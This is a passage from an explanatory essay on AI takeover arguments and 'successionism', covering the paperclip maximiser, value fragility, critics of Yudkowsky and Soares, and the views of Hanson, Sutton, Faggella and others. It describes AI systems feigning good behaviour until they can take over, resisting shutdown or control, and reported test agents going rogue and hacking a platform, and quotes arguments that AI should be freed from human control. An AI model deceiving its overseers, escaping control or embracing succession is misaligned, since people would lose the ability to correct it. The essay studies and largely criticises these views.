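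A more modest goal does not necessarily help. Suppose the AI only has to make a million clips, and after making them it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it should turn an asteroid into counting equipment to reach 99.99999 per cent, because it has no better use for the asteroid. It would stop earlier only if its designers had built it to stop once it was sure enough, or to weigh the resources it used against the extra certainty. The argument is strongest for machines that maximise a single measure. Roko's objection to Yudkowsky in 2008, that not every mind works like this, applies here too.

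**Few goals lead to a good future.** A solar system filled with paperclips, staples or digits of pi would contain no one living a good life. For a powerful AI to bring about a good future, its goals must refer, directly or indirectly, to the things that make a future good, and most possible goals don't. However, engineers do not choose an AI's goals at random, so the rarity of suitable goals matters only if their methods for giving an AI the goals they intend are poor. The argument so far has not shown that these methods are poor.

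**A far more intelligent agent gets its way.** Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. Good's intelligence explosion is the main reason to expect this, because a short head start would grow quickly. While the paperclip maker is weak, it has reason to make clips for the office and behave well, since its owners would otherwise switch it off. It stops cooperating when it no longer needs them, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". So good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of good goals, at least if the AI can already foresee the consequences of misbehaving.

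The catastrophe in the paperclip example requires an AI with both a goal that leaves people out and the power to ignore them. If several AIs of similar strength kept one another in check, the paperclip maker might have to bargain for steel rather than take it.

### How a near miss could lose almost everything

Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser on purpose, and a more realistic AI might have goals fairly close to ours. Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that even such an AI might not create a fairly good future. He thought that a future whose goals did not inherit human morals in reliable detail "will contain almost nothing of worth".

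Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine minds that have all human values but one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made great discoveries and helped its friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that this last mind was possible.

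Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because human boredom is only one way to solve a general problem. An agent that doesn't yet know the best option should try new ones, but each trial takes time it could spend on the best option found so far. An efficient agent therefore explores until another trial no longer looks worth the time, then indefinitely repeats the best option it has found. Humans still want some novelty after they have found something excellent, which he attributed to the particular way evolution built them.

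Moravec looked forward to machine minds partly for their new stories. But if Yudkowsky is right, the desire for new stories is itself a human value, and machines that did not inherit it might produce something extremely repetitive.

*Value is Fragile* is more a statement of the view than a proof. Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would draw on three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. His examples also remove a value entirely rather than getting its strength slightly wrong. A mind slightly less prone to boredom than humans might fill the universe with lives that we would find somewhat monotonous but still well worth living. The damage also depends on how much power the mind has. Humans disagree about values all the time without ruining everything, partly because none of them controls the whole future.

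### Successors worth having

Yudkowsky expected readers to call him provincial for wanting human values to shape the future. He replied that he had no objection to a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and that he expected one if things went right. But he argued that the wish for such a future is found in human brains, and that a paperclip maker does not share it. In his view, a wonderful and alien future will not come about unless someone who wants it has influence over what happens.

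Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, made the same case because he was tired of people mistaking him for a "carbon chauvinist", someone who values only biological life. He wrote that he would count it as a win if the future were full of weird artificial minds having their own sort of fun. In one of his parables, kindly humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen, who would like to murder them and lay eggs in their corpses but finds them too powerful. The humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect one another, and the drones reply that this is "a you thing", meaning a trait of humans rather than of sentient beings in general.

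In another parable, Soares describes an engineer who is reassured because an AI's values will surely be complex. The AI then destroys all life within reach and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The puppets never repeat themselves, so the result is complex in the technical sense, but there is no audience. Complexity was part of what attracted Moravec and Minsky to machine descendants. The parable shows that complexity alone is not enough, although it does not show that an AI would want puppet shows.

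Bostrom hoped for more than tolerance of strange minds. He wrote in *Transhumanist Values* that transhumanists want to develop values beyond the ones humans now have. In his *Letter from Utopia* (2010), a posthuman writes to a present-day human as "the closest of kin" and hopes that the reader will grow into the writer, as a seed grows into a flower. Moravec also thought of his machines as kin, but Bostrom's posthuman is what the reader might become, and it invites the reader to choose its life. In 2022, Soares wrote an essay called *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, though he did not think superintelligent AI was sufficient for one.

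Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in the comments under Soares's essay that cosmopolitan values do not come for free, but disputed that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. If an AI cared even a trillionth as much about humans as about its other goals, it might leave them a trillionth of the universe's resources, which would be plenty. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that controlled the galaxy could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up about one part in 200 billion billion of the galaxy's starlight.

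Soares replied that an AI could care about humans a little, but in the wrong way. He wrote that he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend the same money on turning them into beings who understand friendship, even though the fish might not want that. Similarly, an AI with a slight concern for humans might grant their wishes in a way that ruined them. Christiano thought ordinary kindness was less strange than this, because someone who wants to help a creature will usually look for another way to help if they notice that it doesn't want to be murdered.

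Christiano's argument is the stronger one if the AI has any such concern at all, but he did not claim that it would. He thought an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. Sparing Earth would also put an AI at a much greater disadvantage at the beginning, when it had few other resources and humans might still build a rival. Even if humans survived on one planet, nearly everything Soares hoped for would be lost if puppet shows filled the rest of the galaxy. That outcome would be an existential disaster under Bostrom's 2002 definition.

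### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also explain why engineers would fail to give an AI the goals they intend, which the paperclip argument did not. Engineers grow a modern AI's goals instead of writing them. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favored ancestors who reproduced but gave humans other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

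Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that almost no such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of happy people. They write that an AI would be as unlikely to create one by accident as humans would be to build every house from a prime number of stones. Finally, they argue that engineers will have only one try. People can test and correct an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone. After that, the methods must already work, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They want governments to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

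Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Their best point is that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds a tiny fraction of the information in a brain, while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. The human genome holds about six billion bits. On Bostrom's 1998 figures the brain has 500 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection it would hold about 80,000 times as much. They think training resembles a child's upbringing more than it resembles evolution, and people raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest do usually grow up to condemn it.

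This weakens the ice cream analogy considerably, but controlling every number in a network does not give trainers control over its motives. They reward behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour during training. Even the example of lending is only partly reassuring, because medieval merchants who had learned that interest was sinful devised contracts that earned it under another name.

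Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most conceivable motives for sharing cookies are not generous. Yet nobody seriously suspects poison without specific evidence. The comparison is a good reply to arguments that only count possible goals. It is less reassuring about AI, because people trust the coworker after long experience of other humans, including some who had the chance to poison someone. Current models provide some evidence of how closely AIs trained on human writing resemble humans, and both sides say that evidence supports them.

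Their other main complaint is that the theory makes no predictions that anyone could test before it is too late. A commenter under their essay replied that there can be good reasons to expect a danger to appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument for this still counts. That is true, but people should usually be less confident in a conclusion when nobody can check the argument for it against experience, so the reply does not justify the near certainty in the book's title.

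Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worry about superintelligence. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier argued that the book's claim that we have only one try depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden leap from AI below human level to AI far above it. The book hardly defends this assumption. If progress is continuous, people can learn from AIs that are strong enough to cause trouble but not to take over. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world.

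Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. In the book's online appendix, he and Soares answer a similar objection by imagining people who try to enslave dragons. How slowly the dragons grow up makes little difference, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Their point is that however gradual the progress, there must be a first time when AIs could take over if they tried, and an AI that was only waiting for its chance would behave well until then.

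Continuous progress still helps, because AIs may misjudge their chances or gamble on poor odds, and failed attempts would warn people. Collier notes that even the proponents of AI 2027, a scenario she considers fairly extreme, expect years in which people could catch AIs seeking power. The dispute is about how much people could learn from AIs too weak to take over about AIs that could succeed. If they could learn a lot, slow progress makes the problem much easier, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a fast takeoff more than they admit.

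Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky already expected AIs to have alien values in 2006, when he thought programmers would design them by hand. If he answers that the danger comes from superintelligence itself and not from any method of building it, then the book's chapter on how engineers grow AIs does little to support its conclusion.

The philosopher William MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 per cent, and favoured many partial remedies over a worldwide halt. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, objected that critics had caricatured the book. He said Yudkowsky and Soares thought current safety research was insufficient for superintelligence, not irrelevant to it. MacAskill answered that if today's research helps somewhat, and future AIs can help with more of it, their confidence that only a halt would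 make a difference is even harder to understand.

MacAskill's best guess was that once AIs had fully automated AI research, they would compress three to five years of progress into one. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger jump, and said this part of the question might explain why he was more optimistic than some of his colleagues. Another commenter asked him in return why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, pointed out in the same discussion that the practical decisions depend mostly on much weaker claims than the one in the book's title. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he called the book's first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, though he remained unpersuaded of its thesis.

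## People who still defend machine succession, and their critics

Yudkowsky, Soares and the reviewers of their book disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone, but they agree that it would be terrible. Some people who build or study AI don't share that judgement, because they believe machines may rightly replace humanity as the main bearers of intelligence and value. This view is now called successionism.

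### Robin Hanson's literal descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, revived the idea of mind children in his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. He credits the phrase to Moravec and Minsky. Like Moravec, he counts culture as heredity, but he means it more literally. He defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you shape how you and your descendants behave. For billions of years these were mostly in DNA, but he thinks that most of those in humans have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. He argues that people are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, love, friendship, law and liberty, and that AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. AIs will therefore carry our genes in his sense, which he says makes them "literally our descendants".

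Hanson concludes that people who fear AI have mistaken their own offspring for invaders. He argues that evolution made us afraid of strange and powerful rivals, but that it also selects for parents who favour their descendants, even very different ones, so fighting them would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares AI to settling space. Someone might oppose settlement because the people in space would eventually dominate and might kill those who stayed on Earth. Hanson replies that nobody lives in space yet, so for now the two groups are only two kinds of possible descendants, and evolution gives no general reason to be hostile to one of them.

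Natural selection explains why people have certain instincts, but it doesn't oblige anyone to follow them. A couple who decide not to have children also make an evolutionary mistake, but few people think they do wrong. Hanson also weakens his own analogy by allowing, in a parenthesis, that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to do badly in space. Many parents could say the same about AI, because their grandchildren will have human brains, which may be of little use in a world built for artificial minds.

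Hanson's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his premise. He wants people to free their artificial descendants to choose what they become, and he describes aligned AIs as "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". (Moravec, by contrast, was content to keep superior minds in bondage as long as they stayed on Earth.) But Hanson counts AIs as descendants only as long as they carry human traits, and free minds may drop those traits. If each generation of AIs keeps 95 per cent of the traits it received, and a new generation arrives every six months, little more than a third of the original traits remain after ten years. Hanson could reply that human culture drifts as well, and that a medieval peasant would find much of modern life repulsive. That is fair, but the peasant's descendants still laugh and fall in love, partly because they inherited human brains, and AIs have nothing similar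 to limit how far they change.

Hanson considered the danger remote in any case. In 2023 he thought AIs were at least decades from replacing humans at most job tasks, and that developers monitored AI agents so closely that one would have to change very suddenly to become murderous. Later events undercut some of this reassurance. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for developing AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude already wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September. Monitoring can evidently fail, and AIs have already begun to help make their descendants, though neither fact shows that AIs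 are murderous.

### Richard Sutton and the argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that control will inevitably pass to AI and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He restated the argument in four steps to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

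1. No government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AIs or to humans whom AI has enhanced.

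The first step is true today, but people sometimes hold back from a technology without a world government. Scientists produced a cloned sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no credible report of a cloned person. But cloning people offers little money or military power. AI offers plenty of both, which is why Vinge thought no ban on it could hold. The fourth step depends on how large the gap in intelligence is. The cleverest citizens don't usually run their countries, so a modest advantage in intelligence does not guarantee power, though the much larger advantage humans have over chimpanzees did give humans power over them.

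Whether a takeover is inevitable also depends heavily on how long Sutton allows. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone builds an AI that takes over. The chance of avoiding a takeover for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent, and for a thousand years it is about 0.004 per cent. In this sense almost anything that stays possible is inevitable, including nuclear war, and people don't treat that as a reason to stop trying to prevent one. The result also requires the yearly risk to stay roughly constant. If it started at 1 per cent and people halved it every decade, the total chance of a takeover would never exceed about 18 per cent.

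Even if all four steps are sound, they show only that a succession will happen. I. J. Good, who was pessimistic in his last years, could have accepted all of them. To conclude that the succession would be good, Sutton needs a further premise about value, such as that the most intelligent beings ought to rule. Someone who holds that premise can make the case without arguing that succession is inevitable.

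If nothing can prevent a succession, trying to prevent it is a waste of effort, and Sutton is right that people should prepare. But preparing could mean working hard on what goals the machines will have, as Bostrom urged Yudkowsky to do in 1998. Sutton's conclusion leaves a wide choice open, because enhanced humans and a machine that kills everyone would both count as succession.

Sutton has a separate reason for not minding machine succession. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints part of a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. In it, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. He complains that in discussions of AI it's "just assumed we want to be able to control them." When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was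 "anything sacred about human DNA".

Parents do not want an off switch for their children, but they restrain them, and nobody thinks a parent must let a grown-up son kill them. Children are also safe to set free partly because they have human feelings, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that AIs will have anything similar. Someone can agree that DNA is not sacred and still object to killing eight billion people, since DNA is hardly what most people value in one another.

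Newspapers and magazines sometimes make such views sound more sinister than they are. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's summary of Price's essay on the website Futurism, describes people who are "actually pretty okay" with the prospect, which is much milder than the headline. Sutton also gave his opinion to a national newspaper under his own name, so it was not secret.

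### Inevitable but unwelcome

Many people in the industry seem to accept the forecast without liking it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that AI developers share a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He published the lecture as an essay the next month in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily his employer's.

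In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) tells of a man at one of the big AI companies who fits Ball's description. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over a permanently powerless humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could stop it from arriving. He still preferred this to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

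Ball said he despised the consensus, and he had some evidence against it. If someone had described today's AI systems to a believer five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. This is a fair point about the speed of change, but it does not address the long-run claim. Ball conceded that he might be wrong if companies run entirely by AI, like those Moravec forecast, began to beat human competitors.

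The belief may also be self-fulfilling. Teslo reports that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. A single company may well be unable to stop the race by dropping out, because its rivals would carry on, but all the companies together, or their governments, might still be able to stop it. If each developer assumes that joint action would fail just because acting alone would, nobody will try to organise an agreement, and the outcome will look inevitable afterwards.

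### Any successor, or only a worthy one

People who welcome succession differ over how much they require of the successor. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to have required little. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel recalls that Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want to let digital minds take over. The public knows Page's side of the argument through other people's accounts. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page regarded digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and was almost sure that things would go well if people left digital minds free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital minds would not destroy everything people care about.

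The charge of speciesism does not answer Musk's question, because someone with no preference for humans could still ask whether the machines would produce anything of value.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded a movement called effective accelerationism in 2022. It aims to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity. Samuel quotes him calling it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But Bostrom's paperclip maker would be extremely intelligent and would spread to the stars, so someone who values the growth of intelligence for its own sake has no obvious reason to reject it.

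Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, does have a reason. He wants to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future instead of them. He sets two main conditions:

- The successor must be conscious, so that its existence is worth something to itself.
- It must be able to go on creating new abilities and new kinds of value, which he calls autopoiesis.

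Bostrom's uninhabited society of economic modules fails the first condition. A machine that only ever makes paperclips fails the second, even if it is conscious. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asks why people should insist on the torch if an AI could carry the flame much further.

On this point Faggella is closer to Soares than to Verdon. Soares would welcome a future full of strange artificial minds enjoying themselves. But he and Faggella disagree about the people who are alive when the successor arrives and don't want to be replaced. Neither of Faggella's conditions requires the successor to spare them.

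Setting conditions for a worthy successor also requires a way to enforce them. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to appear worthy until it had it. Someone therefore has to keep the candidate under control until it has met the conditions, and be able to correct or refuse it if it fails. By Samuel's account, successionists think it wrong to keep the machines down or even to align them with human values, but anyone who would accept only a worthy successor needs much of the research that this attitude rejects.

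### The symposium in New York

Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors that Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. One guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, protested that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

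Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he wanted AI to work out the best way to merge with humans. He thought people should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours, and he accepted that not everyone would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said that on the cosmic level he was "okay with it" even if nobody did, because AIs had been trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

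His reason is weaker than Hanson's. Hanson at least requires AIs to keep laughter, law and friendship, whereas a paperclip-making AI could learn a great deal about the human spirit from every book ever written and still not value it.

Samuel concludes that successionism "is not a fringe view". The article shows that it has sympathisers inside leading companies, but a meeting of invited enthusiasts cannot show how many there are. Carson, for one, attended without agreeing. Samuel's list of powerful allies is also uneven. It includes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he once wrote to Verdon on social media that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Altman was boasting about speed, and by November 2026 he was publicly opposing any handover of the future to AI.

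Musk may have moved in the opposite direction. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Teslo also thinks Musk has accepted the idea, and quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, *The Silicon Man*, that also describes humans as an intermediary step. But Musk's post doesn't say that people should disappear, and he has backed technology that would link brains with computers so that humans keep up. It is hard to tell from one sentence whether he now sides with Page.

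### Jan Kulveit's explanation from comfort

In his October 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation of why successionism spreads. He argues that some ideas outcompete others because they predict the world well, and some because they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between things a person already believes. AI builders have such a conflict if they think of themselves as good people but also suspect that their work may end humanity. In his account, successionism relieves this conflict because it makes the end of humanity a happy ending, in which the builders are heroes with history on their side.

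Kulveit adds a newer influence, chatbots that claim to be conscious or that form close bonds with their users. These chatbots tend to get people to preserve and spread them. They usually promote ideas milder than machine succession, such as a partnership between humans and AI in some cosmic evolution, but these ideas may make people readier to accept succession itself.

The explanation is plausible for some people, perhaps including the cheerful researcher at the symposium, but it fits others badly. Hanson had left AI research thirty years before he wrote his essay. Yudkowsky embraced the Singularity as a teenager, before he had built anything that could make him feel guilty, and Moravec was still at school when he worked out his argument for replacing neurons. The man Teslo met had the same conflict as other builders, but he settled it by resignation and still thought the outcome was bad.

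Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but his explanation that builders believe it because it comforts them cannot show this. If comfort fully explained the belief, builders would be equally likely to hold it whether or not it was true. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable whether a claim is true or false leaves the odds of the claim unchanged. The builders' opinion would therefore give nobody else a reason to think successionism right or wrong.

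A critic could explain the other side's views in the same way, by saying that people believe in AI catastrophe because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret on which the fate of the world depends. That may be true of a few of them, but it has no bearing on whether an AI would resist being switched off. Kulveit's account is useful mainly as a warning to people who work on AI and find successionism attractive, since they have a motive to check the arguments for it less carefully.

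### How many people agree

There is no good survey of how many AI researchers would welcome a succession. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before writing about it, thinks outright successionism is uncommon there. She much more often found a view she calls handoverism, whose supporters want people to survive but to entrust the direction of their future to AI. This is still a succession, because control passes to machines, but it is closer to the comfortable retirement in Moravec's plan than to the extinction that follows it.

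Teslo's main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could satisfy themselves of this, and asks what democracy would mean afterwards. The blogger Connor Williams says in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that she estimates 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. This is one observer's estimate, and it doesn't measure how many would accept human extinction.

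The American public is much easier to measure. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In November the firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies would count as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives the results:

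| Question | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

The other 41 per cent would not necessarily accept a world run by superintelligent AI, because some people in polls like this are undecided. On the question about work, 15 per cent were unsure and only 20 per cent liked the idea. None of these questions covered whether it would be acceptable for machines to replace humanity altogether. But since most people reject even a future in which AI rules and everyone lives, it seems very unlikely that many would choose one in which no humans survive.

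These poll results make it harder to describe a succession as something humanity chooses. Moravec expected people to adopt robots by choice, but most people in the poll would rather stop. The results do not refute Faggella or Sutton, because a majority can be wrong about what is valuable.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly about handing authority to AI. On the 25th, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

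Rival executives had already spoken against the idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Ball told Mills that the silent consensus was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

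Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he imagined AI systems directing research and ordering humans about, and an economy in which AIs hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. A company slide from several years ago, disclosed in a lawsuit, described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

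Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes from the reply in *Newsweek*. Amodei denied wanting people to "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

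He then accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", Mills (2026) reports in a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He wrote that they repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism. These people all sell competing products, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so each side had commercial reasons for what it said.

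Amodei's distinction answers some of the evidence against him. Giving an AI control of a car or a hospital monitor is delegating a task, and most people already accept autopilots. The remark about resources is harder to dismiss, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he offered it only as one possible future and added that the AIs' decisions might derive from human values. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks in his reply.

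Readers who followed the matter closely disagreed about the denial. Williams does not believe it, and thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it had full company approval.

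Wang, Altman and Amodei all rejected a handover to machines, and none of them defended Page's side of the quarrel with Musk. But delegating tasks to AI may gradually lead to AI governing. If people delegate each decision to AI because it decides better, their government could end up voting on budgets and laws that only machines understand. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

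Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies know the public doesn't want a handover to AI, but have no workable plan for avoiding one. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes people can stay in charge by using well-behaved AIs to watch over the others. Mowshowitz says that Barak accepts this will fail at the current pace of progress and doesn't know a good way to limit that pace.

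## Did the two sides predict the same future?

People who welcome machine successors and people who dread them are partly reacting to the same forecast. Both groups expected machines to overtake humans within a few decades and then take control, but they expected the machines to have very different goals.

The table compares five of the forecasters. Apart from the date, Yudkowsky's column gives his views from 2001 onwards.

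| | Moravec | Minsky | Vinge | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of human-level AI | 2040, later 2050 | No firm date | 2005–2030 | Fast enough hardware by 2004–2024 | Within his readers' lifetimes (1999) |
| Speed of what follows | A long retirement for humans, then a swift end | Rapid once programs improve themselves | Too fast for humans to predict | Perhaps fast enough for one AI to take control | Weeks or hours, as a cautious assumption |
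| Do humans join by uploading? | Some do, mostly in space | Yes, by replacing the brain piece by piece | In the best case | Yes, if things go well | Only if people solve alignment first |
| Who sets the machines' motives? | People, then natural selection in space | Designers, if they take enough care | Competition, which defeats strict rules | Designers, if they learn how | A training process that nobody fully controls |
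| Do human values carry over? | Largely | Only with care | Doubtful | Not by default | Almost certainly not by default |

The dates match only roughly. Moravec forecast robots that could do any human job, whereas Bostrom's range is for supercomputers that are as fast as a brain but might still lack the right software. Minsky denied making the one firm forecast a journalist attributed to him.

The forecasters also differed in how sure they were. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains that Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be more certain that the Singularity would come than how. Bostrom thought it likely, but only if current trends in technology continued and superintelligence was feasible. Still, nobody's hope or fear depended on whether the date was 2030 or 2050.

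Speed does not separate the two groups either. Minsky expected rapid change and still looked forward to mind children, while Bostrom's rich society with nobody in it comes about gradually. Uploading doesn't separate them in principle, because Bostrom wanted people to become posthuman as much as Minsky did. But it matters whether uploading comes in time. Claude helped Levent Alpöge of Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but nobody has yet uploaded a human mind. The most likely successors at the moment have therefore never been human, and Minsky's point that there is no "us" and "them" doesn't cover them.

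The remaining question is where the machines' motives would come from. Moravec conceded in 2026 that people do not write a neural network's motives, but someone can accept this and still hope that machines will absorb decent values from the people whose words they learn from. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought machines would not acquire such values without special effort. If the orthogonality thesis is right, greater intelligence won't give machines good values, so those values must come from how people build and train them.

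### The odds at which the verdict flips

A simple example with invented figures shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a future in which humans stay in charge is worth 100, a future run by machines that share our values is worth 120, and a future run by machines that don't is worth 0.

If the probability that values carry over is *p*, succession is worth 120 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 120*p*. Someone who puts *p* at 95 per cent will value succession at 114 and welcome it. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent will value succession at 6 and consider it a disaster. The judgement changes at about 83 per cent, where 120*p* equals 100. These two people agree about what each outcome is worth, so arguing about ethics would not bring them any closer.

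The threshold is high because succession puts 100 at risk to gain 20. Even someone who thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that values will carry over should oppose succession.

The threshold is lower if humans are in danger anyway. Moravec thought that people who stay as they are will sooner or later face a disaster they cannot survive. If the human future has only a 50 per cent chance of lasting, its expected value is 50, and the threshold for preferring succession falls to about 42 per cent.

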